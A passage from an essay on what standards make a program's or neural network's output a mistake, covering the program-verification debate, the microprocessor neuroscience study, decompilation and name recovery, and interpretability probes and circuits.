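5(r − 32) ≤ 9x < 5(r − 32) + 5.

The division instruction produces the whole number q for which 5q ≤ 9x < 5q + 5, and the last instruction sets r to q + 32, so the routine meets this specification. The nearest-degree thermometer must satisfy |9x − 5(r − 32)| ≤ 2.5. When x = 21, the routine gives r = 69 and the left side is 4, so it fails. Both results follow from the code. Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles every such question, but even such a method could not determine which specification to use.

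In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer grants that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but denies that they can do so for programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concludes that verification cannot, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee performance. The overheated processor is an example, because a proof about whole numbers cannot prevent a cell from failing.

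Fetzer's article angered computer scientists, and *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by Barwise, collects the more careful replies. Bevier and two colleagues treated verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions instead of mathematical certainty. They thought the difference between a physical gate and its Boolean function was small enough to ignore. Dobson and Randell held that a proof rules out some kinds of error but cannot establish that a program will execute correctly. Barwise noticed that these replies concede something to Fetzer. He regards verification as applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model of the computer, and they hold for the real computer as far as the model fits. The same is true of theorems about the solar system, and models of computers are better than most.

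In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) accuses Fetzer of confusing programs, which are mathematical objects, with the code that a machine executes. He accepts that nobody can formally verify code, but argues that the step from program to code is so reliable that proofs about programs remain useful. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) offers a quicker refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that a program running on real hardware meets it. This refutes the bare claim that verification is impossible, but the proof is of no practical use because every behaviour satisfies such a specification.

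By 1990 the disagreement had narrowed. Fetzer (1990) contrasted the view that proofs absolutely guarantee performance with the view that they provide relative, inconclusive evidence, and insisted that people also have to test the system. Few verifiers would object. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. He adds that tests are a weak substitute for proof, because software can pass every test and still fail under one odd condition. For example, testing the routine on ordinary inputs would not reveal what happens at 477,218,589.

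### Whether the specification fits the world

Fetzer's objection concerns the step from the program to the machine. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) had already raised a problem that remains even if the machine is perfect. He argues that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that the program and the specification, both formal descriptions, are compatible. He wants computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness".

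His example is a program that factors a number C. The specification requires numbers A and B with A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. She adds the requirement that neither A nor B may be 1, and a new version of the program returns −1 and −14. Both versions meet their specifications, but neither does what she wanted.

More careful wording might fix the factoring program, but Smith thinks no specification can include everything its author relies on. If a buyer orders a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, a cold plastic bag could meet the temperature requirement, but the buyer would be unhappy with it. The requirement is also too strict, since a good refrigerator will fail it if someone runs a toaster inside.

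A specification relies on a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that the program deals with. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith sees no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem, because the designers would have based the specification on the same model, which left out the moon. A simulation based on that model would have missed it too. Rapaport recalls a demonstration in which a robot that moved blocks failed to pick up one that was out of place, but its program went on executing "perfectly".

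Verification researchers largely accept this part of the criticism. Barwise distinguishes program correctness, where the machine carries out a given algorithm, from computer system correctness, where it carries out the intended task in the world. Proving the second requires a reliable model of the surroundings and the users, including what they believe about the program and how quickly they can move a mouse. Hähnle says that a program has to come with an application context. In Java, for example, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 overflows to −2,147,483,648, and only the context determines whether that is an error. Paulson reports that the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test whether its programming interface is what they intended.

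The mismatch with the world also seems to cause more harm in practice than the failures Fetzer had in mind, though the evidence for this is expert judgement rather than counts of incidents. A blog post by egdaylight quotes the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson as saying that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Hähnle similarly finds that many incidents blamed on software involve people who misunderstood the application context.

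### Standards for trained networks

A trained neural network's parameters and the arithmetic that combines them form a program, although nobody wrote it line by line. If a faulty chip corrupts a multiplication, the result is a mistake by that program's standard. But when people complain that a network gave a wrong answer, the chips have usually done the arithmetic correctly. The answer is then a mistake only by some other standard, which could be the training objective, the developer's stated intent or the function the network serves in use.

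These can all disagree. Suppose a company trains a small network to replace the routine, using readings from its old thermometers. For an input of 21, 30% of the readings are 69, from units that drop fractions, and 70% are 70, from units that round to the nearest degree. Training minimises the average squared difference between the network's output y and the recorded reading. For this input, the average is

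0.3(y − 69)² + 0.7(y − 70)².

The average squared error is lowest at y = 69.7, where it equals 0.21, compared with 0.30 for an output of 70 and 0.70 for 69. The company promises in its documentation that the network gives the nearest whole degree. A warehouse then buys the network to calculate bills under a tariff that drops fractions.

| Standard | Best output for 21 |
|---|---|
| Training objective | 69.7 |
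| Developer's stated intent | 70 |
| Function in use at the warehouse | 69 |

If the network returns 69.7, it scores as well as the objective allows, but neither the company nor the warehouse gets the number it needs.

The training objective is the most precise of these standards, and anyone with the training records can calculate it. But it measures degrees of fit, with no threshold at which a poor output becomes a mistake. It also depends on the choice of formula, since the best output would be 70 if it used absolute instead of squared differences. And it covers only the recorded inputs. If the readings stop at 40 degrees, two networks can have identical scores and give very different outputs for 300, so the objective does not distinguish plus from quus any better than the speaker's past sums did. One could extend it to the average error over all the inputs the network will receive, but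 someone would have to specify those inputs and their right answers.

The developer's intent can apply to inputs that nobody recorded, and by that standard the training data itself can be wrong, as the readings of 69 are here. For temperatures, the company can write its intent as a formula and try to prove that the network satisfies it. But nobody has a formula that defines a cat in terms of pixels, which is a large part of the reason for training a network to recognise cats in photographs. In that case, the developer may have to rely on labelled examples, with the same gaps as before.

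Whether an output is a mistake also depends on whose intent counts. Smith imagines a people who want peace and a president who thinks this requires a strong defence. The defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, the weapons designers ask for radar monitoring, and at the end of the chain a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still not do what anyone above him wanted. The intentions of a network's developers, data labellers and paying customers can differ just as much.

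A standard based on use reflects what people currently rely on the network for, including purposes its developers never considered. But one network can have many users, so the same output can be a mistake in the warehouse and correct at the weather station. Users can also adapt to a fault. Suppose a network always reads two degrees low, and the staff learn to add two before they adjust the heating. The building is as warm as they want it, and they would be worse off if someone corrected the network without telling them. If use alone sets the standard, the low readings are no longer mistakes, even though the developer promised the true temperature and would still call them a bug.

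## What was recovered from fully known chips and compiled programs

The examples of thermometers and bills show what an analyst might be unable to deduce from a complete mechanical record, but not how much people can deduce in practice. Finding that out requires a system whose mechanics are open to inspection and whose makers know the right answer, such as an old microprocessor or a compiled program whose source code survives.

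### A processor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 processor as though it were a brain. This processor was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. They recorded its activity, damaged it and analysed the results with standard neuroscience methods to see whether these methods would lead to the explanation of a processor that engineering students learn.

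The idea had precedents. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who gathers a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that all those that no longer display video properly have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that video needs the card, but she still can't explain how the card works.

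Jonas and Kording studied a chip whose wiring had already been fully mapped. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon in 72 tiles and traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The team used this wiring diagram to build a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and is accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as if it were an animal, with three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

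An engineer would describe the same chip in terms of modules. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. The arithmetic logic unit combines numbers from the registers, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. This unit contains an eight-bit adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates with a few transistors each. The engineer can say how each module's outputs depend on its inputs.

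These are behavioural facts, though much coarser than a list of transistor states. The test was therefore easier than one that required meaning facts, such as which number in a game stands for the player's remaining lives.

### What the analyses found

Analysing the wiring diagram alone gave the result closest to an engineer's description of the chip. Jonas and Kording used an algorithm to sort the transistors in the region containing three of the registers into types, based on their connections. One type consisted of the clocked transistors, which retain a digit. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa, and another controlled when the registers could read from or write to a shared data line. These types reflect how the transistors are connected, since physically the chip has only one type of transistor. But the algorithm didn't label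 the types, and Jonas and Kording recognised the inverters because they already knew what an inverter was.

The lesion study forced each transistor in turn to stay on and tested whether the simulated console still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to draw a first frame | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

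Jonas and Kording reject the idea that some of the 186 transistors are for Donkey Kong. A transistor helps carry out a simple function, such as addition, that any game might use. One game may depend on it before its first frame and another may not, perhaps because their opening code uses different instructions. Adding a fourth game would probably change how the transistors are grouped. A transistor that is stuck on can also disturb the circuits around it, so a failure doesn't prove that the game needed that transistor to switch.

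Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots how often it fires against some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and plotted the rate against the brightness of the pixel that the console had just displayed. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. They show five, and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The curves probably reflect differences between stages of the game, which change both what is on the screen and what the processor is doing.

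Other measures looked surprisingly like data from brains. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had almost unrelated activity, but a model that treated all 64 as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that differed by region. These rhythms are a by-product of the computation, and modeling the processor as a set of coupled oscillators would make little sense, though researchers who saw such rhythms in a brain might take them as a clue to how its regions communicate.

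Jonas and Kording used Granger causality to trace the flow of information. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. The method correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic. It also falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder while the chip ran Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers during Pitfall. Only someone who already knew how the chip works could tell the true findings from the false ones. Jonas and Kording had also chosen regions that they knew to be functional units, so the analysis relied on knowing part of the chip's organization in advance.

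Finally, they looked for a few underlying signals that could account for the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, takes a table X with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and finds two smaller tables W and H with no negative entries such that

X ≈ WH.

H contains six time courses, and W gives the weight of each one in each transistor's activity. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the time courses with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One time course followed the processor's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the line that indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

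These matches are real, but their names came from the list of 25 signals. Without it, an analyst would have had six unlabelled curves. Even correctly identifying the clock tells an analyst little about how the chip adds two numbers.

### Whether better methods would have worked

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, calls the study controversial. The most obvious objection is that brains differ from processors, since neurons are noisy and each has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. These differences matter for what the study implies about neuroscience, although most of them should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain. They matter much less for what one can learn from the complete mechanics of a computer, since the 6502 is a computer. Medical Xpress (2017) also points out that Jonas and Kording did not try every existing method.

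A more serious objection is that games are poor behaviours for this purpose. Starting any of the three makes the processor fetch, decode, add, compare and store many thousands of times, so damage that stops the game could have affected any of these operations. Jonas and Kording concede this, and say the lesion study could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step. The simulator might allow this, because it could in principle run any code, but neuroscientists can't yet do the same with animals. Jonas and Kording used only games partly to preserve the analogy with neuroscience.

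The recordings also covered very little of what the chip can do. The simulator was too slow to run the games for long, and there was no joystick input, so the data came from the games starting up. If none of the three games used a certain instruction in that time, no statistic of the recordings could show what it does. As Nappa points out in his work on machine code, an analyst who records a machine's full state can tell any two states apart but may not have seen every state. Recorded runs can therefore refute a proposed structure, but they can't establish that it is complete.

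In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that researchers should first divide a behaviour into its component processes through careful experiments, and only then look for those processes in the tissue. They cite the microprocessor study in support, along with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know the worm's genome, its cell types and every connection between its neurons, but still can't fully explain its behaviour. They compare this with chess, which a person can understand without knowing what the pieces are made of.

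The advice is harder to apply to the 6502 than it seems. A careful study of Donkey Kong would yield rules about barrels and ladders, but these rules belong to the program on the game cartridge, and the same processor runs Pitfall without them. The investigator needs to divide the execution of instructions into components, and someone who had never heard of a stored program might not think to look for that behaviour.

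*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that better theories would most obviously have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The search would not need labels, because a one-bit adder has only three inputs (two digits and a carry from the previous column), so a candidate circuit can be tested on all eight combinations. An algorithm could still take a long time to find the right candidates among 3,510 transistors, and only someone who already knew about adders would think to look for them.

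The wiring therefore determines what the adder does, once somebody has fixed an encoding, and the simulator runs the adder correctly whether or not anyone has noticed it. The failure was one of method and understanding. In their conclusion, Jonas and Kording blame the approaches neuroscientists were taking at the time and don't claim that a neuroscientist could never understand the chip. Their result still gives a reason to distrust the same methods elsewhere. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends that tinnitus researchers test their tools on fully known systems, even trivial ones.

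### What compilation discards

Engineers who analyse compiled programs know about adders, loops, lists and sorting, but they face a different problem because the compiler has removed some of the information they want. In Nappa's distinction, introduced earlier with the name celsius_to_fahrenheit, the compiler may remove provenance but must keep observable behaviour. He counts names, types, intent and the boundaries of data structures as provenance, along with invariants, which are conditions the programmer relied on throughout, such as "a station number is never above 500".

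The two pieces of C source code below each define a record with two whole numbers and a function that applies the routine's formula to the second number.

```
struct reading { int station; int celsius; };
int display(struct reading *r) { return 9 * r->celsius / 5 + 32; }

struct order { int customer; int units; };
int bill(struct order *o) { return 9 * o->units / 5 + 32; }
```

A compiler can translate both functions into exactly the same instructions. They load the 32-bit number that lies four bytes after a given address, multiply it by 9, divide by 5 and add 32. A decompiler might turn those instructions back into this:

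```
int sub_1040(int *a1) { return 9 * a1[1] / 5 + 32; }
```

The decompiled version computes the right values but lacks the original names. It also doesn't show that the two numbers formed a record, since a1[1] is how one would write the second entry in a plain list.

Part of a variable's type determines how the program behaves, and the rest records what the variable stood for in the source code. An analyst can often tell from the instructions how many bytes a number takes up and whether it is signed, because the processor must load the right number of bytes and must treat the number as signed or unsigned to divide it correctly. The instructions are the same whether the number was a temperature or a quantity of goods.

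Videla gives an example of what a name can contribute. A function called square contains only "return 25", so it correctly returns 25 when given 5 but also returns 25 when given 3. A reader of the source code can tell from the name that this is a bug. Once a compiler has dropped the name, the code is just a function that always returns 25, which is not a bug in itself.

Nappa limits his theory to finding a simple program that behaves like a disguised one, much as minimising a finite-state system does. This step often has to come first, because nobody can assign types to code they can't read. But even when it succeeds perfectly, it does not restore the words "celsius" or "units".

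### Matching human concepts to code

Reverse engineers want the lost names because they want to know what the program is about. Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster named this task in their 1993 paper *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*. It consists of discovering the human concepts behind a program and assigning each one to the code that implements it. For example, the concept "reserves an airline seat" can be assigned to code that checks whether a value is available and then calls a function.

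Biggerstaff and colleagues contrast such concepts with programming concepts, such as sorting or numerical integration. The pattern of its algorithm almost completely defines a programming concept, so a tool can recognise it by deduction. Rugaber describes a typical clue for sorting, a pair of loops containing code that compares two elements and sometimes swaps them. A reader who wants to get from operations on numbers to airline seats must instead use what Biggerstaff and colleagues call plausible reasoning, collecting clues from names, comments, layout and knowledge of the subject until she is confident enough to commit to an interpretation. They hold that no algorithm can make this step with complete confidence.

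Their main example comes from a window system written in C. A group of variables with names such as brkpts, brkat and nbrkpts sits between two blank lines. A reader who knows nothing about debuggers can tell that the variables belong together, because they are next to each other, have similar names and share the same size limits. To see what they are for, she has to know how a debugger works. To pause a program at a chosen point, called a breakpoint, the debugger saves the byte of code there and overwrites it with one that triggers an interrupt. When the interrupt arrives, the debugger puts the original byte back. A reader who knows this will expect to find a table of saved bytes, a table of addresses, and functions that save and restore the code, and all of them are there.

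Reverse engineers often have only a stripped binary, which is a compiled program without the table of names that compilers can attach. They would then lack many of the clues that Biggerstaff's readers had in the source code.

| Clue in the source code | In a stripped binary |
|---|---|
| names such as brkat and set_breaks | gone |
| comments such as "Locations of set break points" | gone |
| blank lines around the group | gone |
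| neighbouring declarations | sometimes visible in the layout of memory |
| which functions use which data | mostly still there |
| the message "mdebug: Setting breakpoints at" | still there, because the program prints it |

Even without the message, an expert would probably recognise the breakpoints, because the compiled program still has to save a byte of code, overwrite it and later restore it, and few programs do that for any other reason. Biggerstaff and colleagues treat breakpoints and airline seats alike as human concepts, but a program's behaviour gives far better evidence for breakpoints, which concern the machine itself, than for airline seats, which are outside it. Code that reserves an airline seat could equally reserve a theatre seat or a hospital bed.

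They also built a program, DM-TAO, to do some of the guessing. It contained a domain model, a network that linked each concept to the words and code patterns that typically accompany it. When the program found such clues in a file, activation spread along the weighted links, and it reported every concept whose activation passed a threshold. People set the initial weights by rating each link low, medium or high, and the program adjusted them after users told it which of its guesses were right.

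In one experiment, Biggerstaff and colleagues picked three files with about 600 lines of code and identified 27 important concepts by hand. DM-TAO found 20 of them and reported three others that were wrong. It could propose only concepts in its domain model, and the seven it missed weren't there. One small test on code with its names and comments intact can't show how well the method works in general, and the researchers call their experiments promising but not definitive. They thought concept assignment would "probably never be completely automated", though tools could help people do it faster.

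### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. On this view, names and comments are useful, but even complete source code and good documentation would not supply everything that a compiled program lacks.

Naur takes the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Naur thinks a programmer's theory of a program goes beyond any documentation in at least three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to affairs in the world, say why each part is as it is, and see which existing facility a requested change resembles.

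His evidence includes a case he knew from experience. One group of programmers had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. The first group gave them the full annotated program text, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases the second group proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. These patches would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. About ten years later, after other programmers had modified the compiler without such advice, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

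Naur describes another system, around 200,000 lines long, that monitored industrial production. Programmers who had worked on it since its design found faults using little more than the annotated program text and what they already knew. Programmers at the installation sites had documentation and full guidance from the producer, but still regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily resolve.

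He concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He says that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". A new team may form its own theory, but it will probably differ from the original, so he thinks the team should usually discard the old program text and solve the problem from scratch.

The two cases show that documentation can be insufficient for competent, motivated readers, but not that it always is, and Naur offers no controlled comparison. He argues more generally that a programmer must recognise similarities between situations in the world, and that nobody can reduce these similarities to criteria, just as nobody can for faces or tunes. People may be unable to write such criteria down, but computers now recognise faces because a network can learn the similarities from examples. If Naur's argument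 also fails for programs, it will be because a machine can learn the similarities from many examples, which the text of one program does not supply.

### Learning names from other programs

Variable names suit this approach because examples with known answers are easy to produce. Researchers collect open-source programs and compile them with a table that links each variable to its original name. They remove the table, decompile the result and match the decompiler's placeholders, such as a1, to the names the programmers chose. A neural network learns to predict each name from the surrounding decompiled code. The researchers test the network on programs kept out of the training data and count how often it produces the exact original name.

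*DIRE*, the 2019 paper on restoring variable names, used 164,632 compiled programs from GitHub. Its network recovered the exact name for 74.3% of the variables in the test programs. But programmers copy code, so many functions in the test programs also occurred in the training programs. The network recovered 85.5% of variable names in those functions, but only 35.3% in functions that were absent from the training programs. DIRTY, a 2022 successor, also predicted types and used each variable's size and position in memory. It recovered 66.4% of names and 75.8% of types, but on a different collection of programs, so its results aren't directly comparable with DIRE's.

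The drop from 85.5% to 35.3% suggests that much of the success came from having seen the same code elsewhere. Even the lower figure depends on naming habits learned from other people's programs. Programmers tend to call a loop counter i and the length of a list len, and a network can apply these habits to a new function.

The habits also set a limit on accuracy. Let b be a piece of stripped code and n the name that its programmer used. If a method sees only b, the highest accuracy that it can reach on average is

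Σ_b P(b) · max_n P(n | b),

which means choosing the most common name for each piece of code. Suppose that 100 programs contain the decompiled function above, and that the programmers called its second number celsius in 60 of them, temp in 25 and units in 15. The best strategy is always to answer "celsius", and it will be right 60% of the time. A larger network can't do better, because the 100 functions are identical. In a collection of programs from wholesalers, the most common name might be units, and a network trained on that collection would give a different answer for the same code.

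Seeing more of the program can help narrow the choice. If the display function passes its result to code that prints "°F", temperature becomes much more likely. The compiler keeps such messages, like the one about breakpoints, because users have to see them. But an analyst or a network can use this clue only with some knowledge of what people mean by "°F".

More recent work, such as the 2026 paper *CoDe-R*, uses language models to improve decompiler output. A language model's training text can include manuals and schoolbooks as well as code, and the numbers 9, 5 and 32 appear together in many explanations of Celsius and Fahrenheit. The model may therefore name a1[1] celsius even if it has never processed this function, but that name is wrong for the billing program.

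A score for exact names also measures something narrower than knowledge of meaning. It counts temp as a failure when the original was temperature, and i as a success although that name doesn't describe anything in the world. The right answer is always the programmer's word, regardless of how people use the program. If a network analysed the surplus thermometer chips in the warehouse and returned celsius, the answer would count as correct even though the clerks use the number to bill their customers.

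## How explanation methods attach meanings to parts of a neural network

Researchers who predict variable names for a stripped program can check their guesses against the names its programmers chose, but a neural network has no original names. Researchers still describe parts of networks as detecting curves or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

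The mechanical facts about a neural network are unusually easy to get. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers know a network's weights exactly, can compute its output for any input, and can change any internal value as precisely as they like. When the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers look for meaningful patterns, called features, in these numbers.

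Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two ways, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. It can mean something inside the network, such as a neuron, or a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A researcher can identify a vehicle exactly and still be wrong about its content. In the routine, for example, register A is a vehicle whose content may be a temperature or a bill.

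### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher could use one to investigate whether a language model keeps track of temperatures.

1. She collects weather reports and labels each one with the temperature it describes.
2. She runs the network on each report and saves the activations, h, of one layer.
3. She trains the probe on some of the reports. A linear probe predicts w · h + b, where training adjusts the numbers w and b to fit the labels.
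4. She measures how accurately the probe predicts the labels of the remaining reports.

The researcher supplies the meaning in the first step, when she labels the examples. Training the probe uses only the numbers in her column of labels, so changing the column's heading from "degrees" to "units ordered" would leave the probe and its accuracy the same.

Sometimes the label is a fact about how a program behaves. *CodeRL+* (2025) used probes to test whether a code-writing model's activations for a variable predict the variable's value when the program runs. It found that training the model on how code executes made the activations capture these values better. For the routine, such a probe might predict 68, but it would not show whether 68 is a temperature.

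Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network computed the property, because the probe may have learned to compute it from other information in the activations. Jin and Rinard (2024) note in *Latent Causal Probing* that, on certain tasks, researchers have trained probes to predict random labels about as accurately as real ones.

### Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard (2023) had already devised a test for this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters, small by today's standards, on 500,000 programs for Karel, a robot that students steer around a grid. Five instructions move the robot forward, turn it left, turn it right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text gave five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by a program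 of six to ten instructions that turned each starting grid into its result. The text never included the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations to predict the robot's situation after each instruction the model wrote: its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe scored 82.3%, the geometric mean of its accuracies for the three properties. But the activations may have contained only a record of the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe may have learned to execute those instructions itself.

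To find out, they changed the meanings of the instructions. They swapped right and left in one version. In another, they reassigned more of the instructions, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" turned it left, and the two marker instructions also turned it. A robot that starts facing north and receives the instructions "turn right" and "move" ends up one step east under the original meanings, one step west in the first version, and one step north in the second.

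| Meanings | After "turn right" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| original | at the start, facing east | one square east, facing east |
| right and left exchanged | at the start, facing west | one square west, facing west |
| more widely reassigned | one square north, facing north | one square north, facing west |

The researchers gave the robot's instructions new meanings and worked out where the robot would have been under them. They then trained new probes to predict those positions from the model's original activations. If the activations held only a record of the instructions, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones, but they were harder for every kind of probe.

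| Probe | Original meanings | Right and left exchanged | More widely reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard concluded that the model itself represented the robot's situation. They also trained probes to predict what that situation would be two instructions later, before the model had written those instructions. The best probe was right 77.3% of the time, while assuming that nothing would change was right 75.6% of the time. For predictions one instruction ahead, that assumption did better than the probe. Jin and Rinard suggest that the model has a notion of intent. "Intent" is their label for these measurements, which could also be described as showing that the activations carry some information about the next instructions.

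In their 2024 follow-up, Jin and Rinard found flaws in their own test. Under the original meanings, the marker instructions don't affect the robot's position or direction. Redefining them as turns may have made the task harder, which could explain the drop in accuracy. The model had also seen the final grids, which contained information about the original meanings. In the new test, they used random programs, hid the final grids, and permuted only the three instructions that move or turn the robot, so that neither set of meanings was harder than the other.

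The original meanings kept an advantage, which for states after six to ten instructions was about 12 percentage points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. But when the researchers swapped only right and left, the difference was close to zero. They attribute this to the similarity of the two tasks, since the robot usually follows a mirror image of the same path. They also argue that one positive result from a proper comparison is enough.

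The follow-up also examined meanings that the training texts don't determine. Every training program had six to ten instructions, so no text included the grid after, for example, three. A single text would be consistent with "put marker" meaning "jump to a random location" if the next instruction, "turn right", meant "return to the last position, put a marker, then turn right", because the final grid would be the same. For states after fewer than six or more than ten instructions, the original meanings still had an advantage of about 4 points with one hidden layer and 7 with two. The network therefore seems to have extended the rules as a person would, although its training texts were also consistent with other rules.

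These are meanings in the programming-language sense, since they describe how each instruction changes the grid. The grid could represent a warehouse floor or a computer screen without changing any result in either study.

### Exchanged operators in large models

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test on eleven language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test changed the rules in the prompt rather than the models' activations. Each prompt contained a program in a small C-like language and a formal definition of every operator, and the model had to predict the final values of the program's variables.

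In one condition, the definitions swapped the meanings of familiar operators, such as plus and minus, multiplication and division, and "less than" and "greater than". The routine's formula, 9*x/5 + 32, then means "divide 9 by x, multiply by 5 and subtract 32". For an input of 20 with whole-number division, the answer is −32, and a model that answers 68 has used the ordinary meanings. In another condition, the operators kept their usual meanings but were written with symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which few texts contain.

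Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the formal notation by asking them to match rules with plain English descriptions. Most did so almost perfectly. The table gives the percentage of programs for which each of three models then predicted every final value correctly, using the more fine-grained of two styles of definition.

| Model and programs | Ordinary operators | Exchanged operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
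|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B, short programs by people | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| GPT-5-mini, short programs by people | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs by people | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long random programs | 69 | 39 | 47 |

The short programs had a median of 19 lines and the long ones 794. All these percentages describe the models' behaviour, and anyone with access to the models can check them. The claim that models often rely on associations learned in training would attribute the percentages to a cause inside the models, but the test used only prompts and answers. The evidence for the claim is fairly good, because the unfamiliar symbols required the same rules and mostly caused a smaller drop, so the difficulty of following new rules cannot account for the whole drop. One could strengthen the evidence by counting how many wrong answers are exactly those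 that the ordinary meanings would give.

The label "lean on priors" also doesn't fit all eleven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did hardly any worse on short programs, and newer models may do better on long ones. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in open-source coding models on a simpler task, in which they only had to predict whether a program would run or break a rule, and which rule. For example, when multiplication and division are swapped, "n * 0" is an error and "n / 0" is not.

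Neither study tests what a program's values represent. Thimmaiah and colleagues even replaced meaningful variable names in the short programs with random strings. A model that scored 100% in every column would have applied the definition of plus without any indication of whether it was adding degrees or money.

### Circuit discovery

A researcher looking for a circuit starts from a behaviour. She might notice that a language model completes "20 °C is equal to" with "68 °F", so she collects similar prompts and chooses a score, such as the probability of the correct answer. To find the components that produce the behaviour, she removes components one at a time or replaces their activations with those from a different prompt. Finally, she describes what each remaining component does.

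The researcher introduces meaning first when she chooses the prompts and score, and again when she describes what she finds. The steps in between are mechanical. If she calls the result a temperature-conversion circuit, she has named it after her prompts. The same components might also calculate the shop's bills, and a researcher who had started with billing prompts would have called them a pricing circuit. Testing both kinds of prompt would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to try the other kind.

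Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, compares this work to the way biologists explain an organism, by dividing what it does into simpler operations and looking for the part that performs each one. His example is OpenAI's research on a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit formed during training and was not designed by anyone. The researchers set out to write down its algorithm in a form people could follow, then build that algorithm into a new network from scratch. Rebuilding the circuit tests an explanation more severely than drawing a diagram does, because a misunderstood step could make the new circuit fail.

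"Curve" is also a safer label than "temperature". Whether an image contains a curve depends mostly on its pixels, which are the network's input, so a researcher can draw new curves and see how the circuit responds. "Temperature" refers to how warm it was outside, which she can't determine from the text of a prompt.

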